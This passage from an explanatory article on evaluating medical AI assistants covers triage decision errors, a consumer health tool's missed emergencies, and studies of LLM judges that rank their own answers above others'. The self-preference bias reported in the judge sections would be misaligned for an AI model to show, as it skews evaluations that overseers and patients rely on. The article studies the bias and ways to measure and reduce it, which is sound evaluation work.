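| 60 of 100 | 60% | 240 | 240 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 of 100 | 30% | 320 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 of 100 | 10% | 160 | 160 | 160 | 50 |
| All 300 | | 720 | 420 | 250 | 110 |

In the first group, the assistant's probability is right and its values cause all the avoidable loss. In the second, correcting either the probability or the values would help. In the third, both need correcting. The assistant would still answer "not ill" with accurate probabilities alone, because it gives so little weight to missed illness, or with the hospital's costs alone, because it assigns a low probability to illness.

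The last 110 would remain even with both repairs, since the record can't show exactly who is ill. How the other 610 divides between the probabilities and the costs depends on which the evaluator corrects first. If the probabilities are corrected first, they account for 300 and the costs for 310. If the costs are corrected first, they account for 470 and the probabilities for 140. Averaging the two orders gives 390 for the costs and 220 for the probabilities, but the average is only a convention. The hospital learns more from seeing both orders, because they show that correcting the costs is the better single repair.

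A real assistant also makes noisy decisions, so some of its loss may come from neither source. The evaluator can estimate that part by comparing the assistant's actual loss with that of a simulated agent that has the same fitted costs and reported probabilities but decides without noise. All of this depends on accurate measurement. If the assistant reports half the probability it acts on, the evaluator will find a false belief and an unusual preference whose effects on its decisions cancel out, and may try to repair an assistant that already decides well.

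The calculation also needs an accurate probability of illness for each patient, which one patient's outcome can't provide. For their heart disease and diabetes tasks, Yamin and colleagues estimated this from the frequency of illness in groups of at least 300 similar patients. A hospital would need to follow up even the patients its assistant dismissed, and it may never hear from them again.

The triage experiments offer a simpler check. In an earlier study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, caught only 48% of the cases physicians classed as emergencies. It also sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered the tool, and several other models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. Given one emergency and one other case, the models would assign the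 emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on where a model sets its threshold, so it suggests the underlying model could recognise emergencies but the tool required too much certainty before acting.

Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by about half, without increasing unnecessary referrals. If the values were the only problem, unnecessary referrals should have risen too, because a lower threshold sends more healthy people to hospital. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The tool may not have weighed the two errors consistently. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't access the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested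 or see its instructions.

The physicians' classifications are also partly value judgments, because whether a patient "needs" emergency care depends partly on how much risk the physician will accept. Yamin and colleagues say there is no universally correct way to weigh the two mistakes, and a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably weigh them differently. The main analysis left out 384 cases in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department or could wait a day or two for a doctor. When Yamin and colleagues added more cases and counted uncertain ones as emergencies, the 95% to 99% fell to between 88% and 94%. A later test result showing whether the patient had the disease would be a more independent standard.

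### When another model is the judge

Much of what an assistant writes, such as advice on living with a chronic illness, has no single outcome to check. Experts can judge the answers, but judging thousands would take too long, so evaluators often use a language model instead. If the judge is the model being evaluated, the standard still comes from inside that model. A different model may not be independent either, if its training has given it similar preferences.

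Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured the first problem with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer:

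$$\text{rank bias} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_k - r_j$$

Here *rⱼ* is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and *rₖ* is the rank from another judge *k*. First place is 1, so a positive number means the model placed its own answer closer to the top than the other judge did. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and in simulated consultations it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The study included 13,760 judgments, counting the consultations and other checks.

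| Judge | Rank bias, in places | Own score minus others' score, on a scale of 0 to 5 | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
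| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column would be a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly every rival's, but the other judges also tended to rank them first. Scores can mislead too, because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher than those judges did.

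The rank bias somewhat overstates how far these judges are from neutral, because the outside judges they are compared with also favor their own answers. When a judge moves its own answer up, the other seven must move down by the same total. Correcting for this reduces the average bias from 1.22 places to about 1.07.

One objection to studies of this kind is that a strong model may rightly prefer its own answers. Comparing how different judges rank the same answer largely addresses this, since a good answer should rank highly with everyone. But poor judging can still look like bias. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer at 4.5 on average, which would look like self-preference if the other judges ranked that answer seventh. Poor judging could therefore explain the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers ranked last overall, but not the large bias of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked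 its own answers at about 1.7 on average when the others ranked them at about 4.7.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested the effect of bad judging directly. They looked at cases in which a judge compared its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer, also worse than the better one, and had the judge compare again. If the judge voted for its own bad answer 40% of the time and for the third model's 38% of the time, only the two-point difference would count as self-preference.

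Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained after this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was sometimes large, however. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B supported its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it supported other models' wrong answers.

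This is good evidence that older methods exaggerated the problem, but the judges were mostly models from 2024 or earlier. It doesn't overturn the medical results, which used newer models and a different comparison. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues couldn't apply the same control or tell whether a judge that disagreed with the other seven was wrong.

Some LLM judges are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers of roughly equal quality. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. The difference ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger models weren't reliably less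 biased. But two other language models had decided which answers were equal, so if those two shared a preference, a judge without it could appear biased.

### Tastes that judges share

A judge model from another company does not score its own answers, but it may still share the evaluated model's standard for a good answer. Contreras (2026) found a possible case in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He asked 25 models to describe their own tendencies, such as how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers. Then 151 people and three language models rated samples of the 25 models' behaviour. No judge model rated a model from its own provider.

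On one trait, a broad tendency to adapt to users and engage with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the agreement with the judges. The human and judge ratings correlated reasonably well with each other, at 0.59, so the human ratings weren't just noise.

An evaluator who takes a model's stated aims as the standard could easily be misled. A model might describe itself as responsive, and a model judge might then confirm that its answers are responsive, even though human readers would hardly see a connection. More judges wouldn't reveal the problem if they all had the same taste.

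The evidence is weak, though. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.04, uncorrected for testing several traits, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Averaged over all five traits, self-descriptions barely correlated with ratings by people (0.09) or model judges (0.13). These results better support the conclusion that a model's description of its own behaviour is a poor standard, whether people or models do the judging.

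### What reduces the bias

In the medical study, hiding the models' names made little difference to the rank bias, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Dropping the scoring criteria didn't help either, leaving a bias of 1.26 places.

Explicitly telling a judge model that something is its own work can change its rating. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ingredients that they or other models had picked from a fixed list. The same set scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label said "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, whether or not the label was true. An evaluator should therefore remove any wording about authorship, such as "your previous answer".

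These sets contained no writing by the models, so judges couldn't recognise anyone's style. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two neighbouring scores. Without labels, the remaining self-preference was only 0.003 points, which suggests that style causes much of the bias in judging text.

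In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence by having another model rewrite both answers in one style before the judge compared them. They measured bias as the gap between how often a judge preferred its own answers and how often other strong models preferred them. Rewriting reduced the gap from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Both models are old. Rewriting would also be risky in medicine, where a small change in wording can alter the advice. Length needs separate attention because, in the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

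Judges can also compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and choose the answer that wins on a majority of these criteria. Yang and colleagues tried this with four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, and it reduced the bias by 31.5% on average and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first was less reliable. It sometimes increased self-preference in this study, and Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects.

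For the hospital, the best precaution is probably to use judges from several companies, report their verdicts separately, and have physicians rate a random sample of the same answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend the first two. The physicians' ratings can reveal a preference that all the model judges share, but the hospital should look at more than the overall totals. Chen and colleagues compared the combined verdict of three model judges with human ratings on 100 pairs of answers. The judges preferred the stronger model's answer 66% of the time and the people 63%, but the judges and the people agreed on only 74 pairs. Judges like these could help a hospital choose between two assistants, but they would be poor at finding the individual answers that might hurt a patient.
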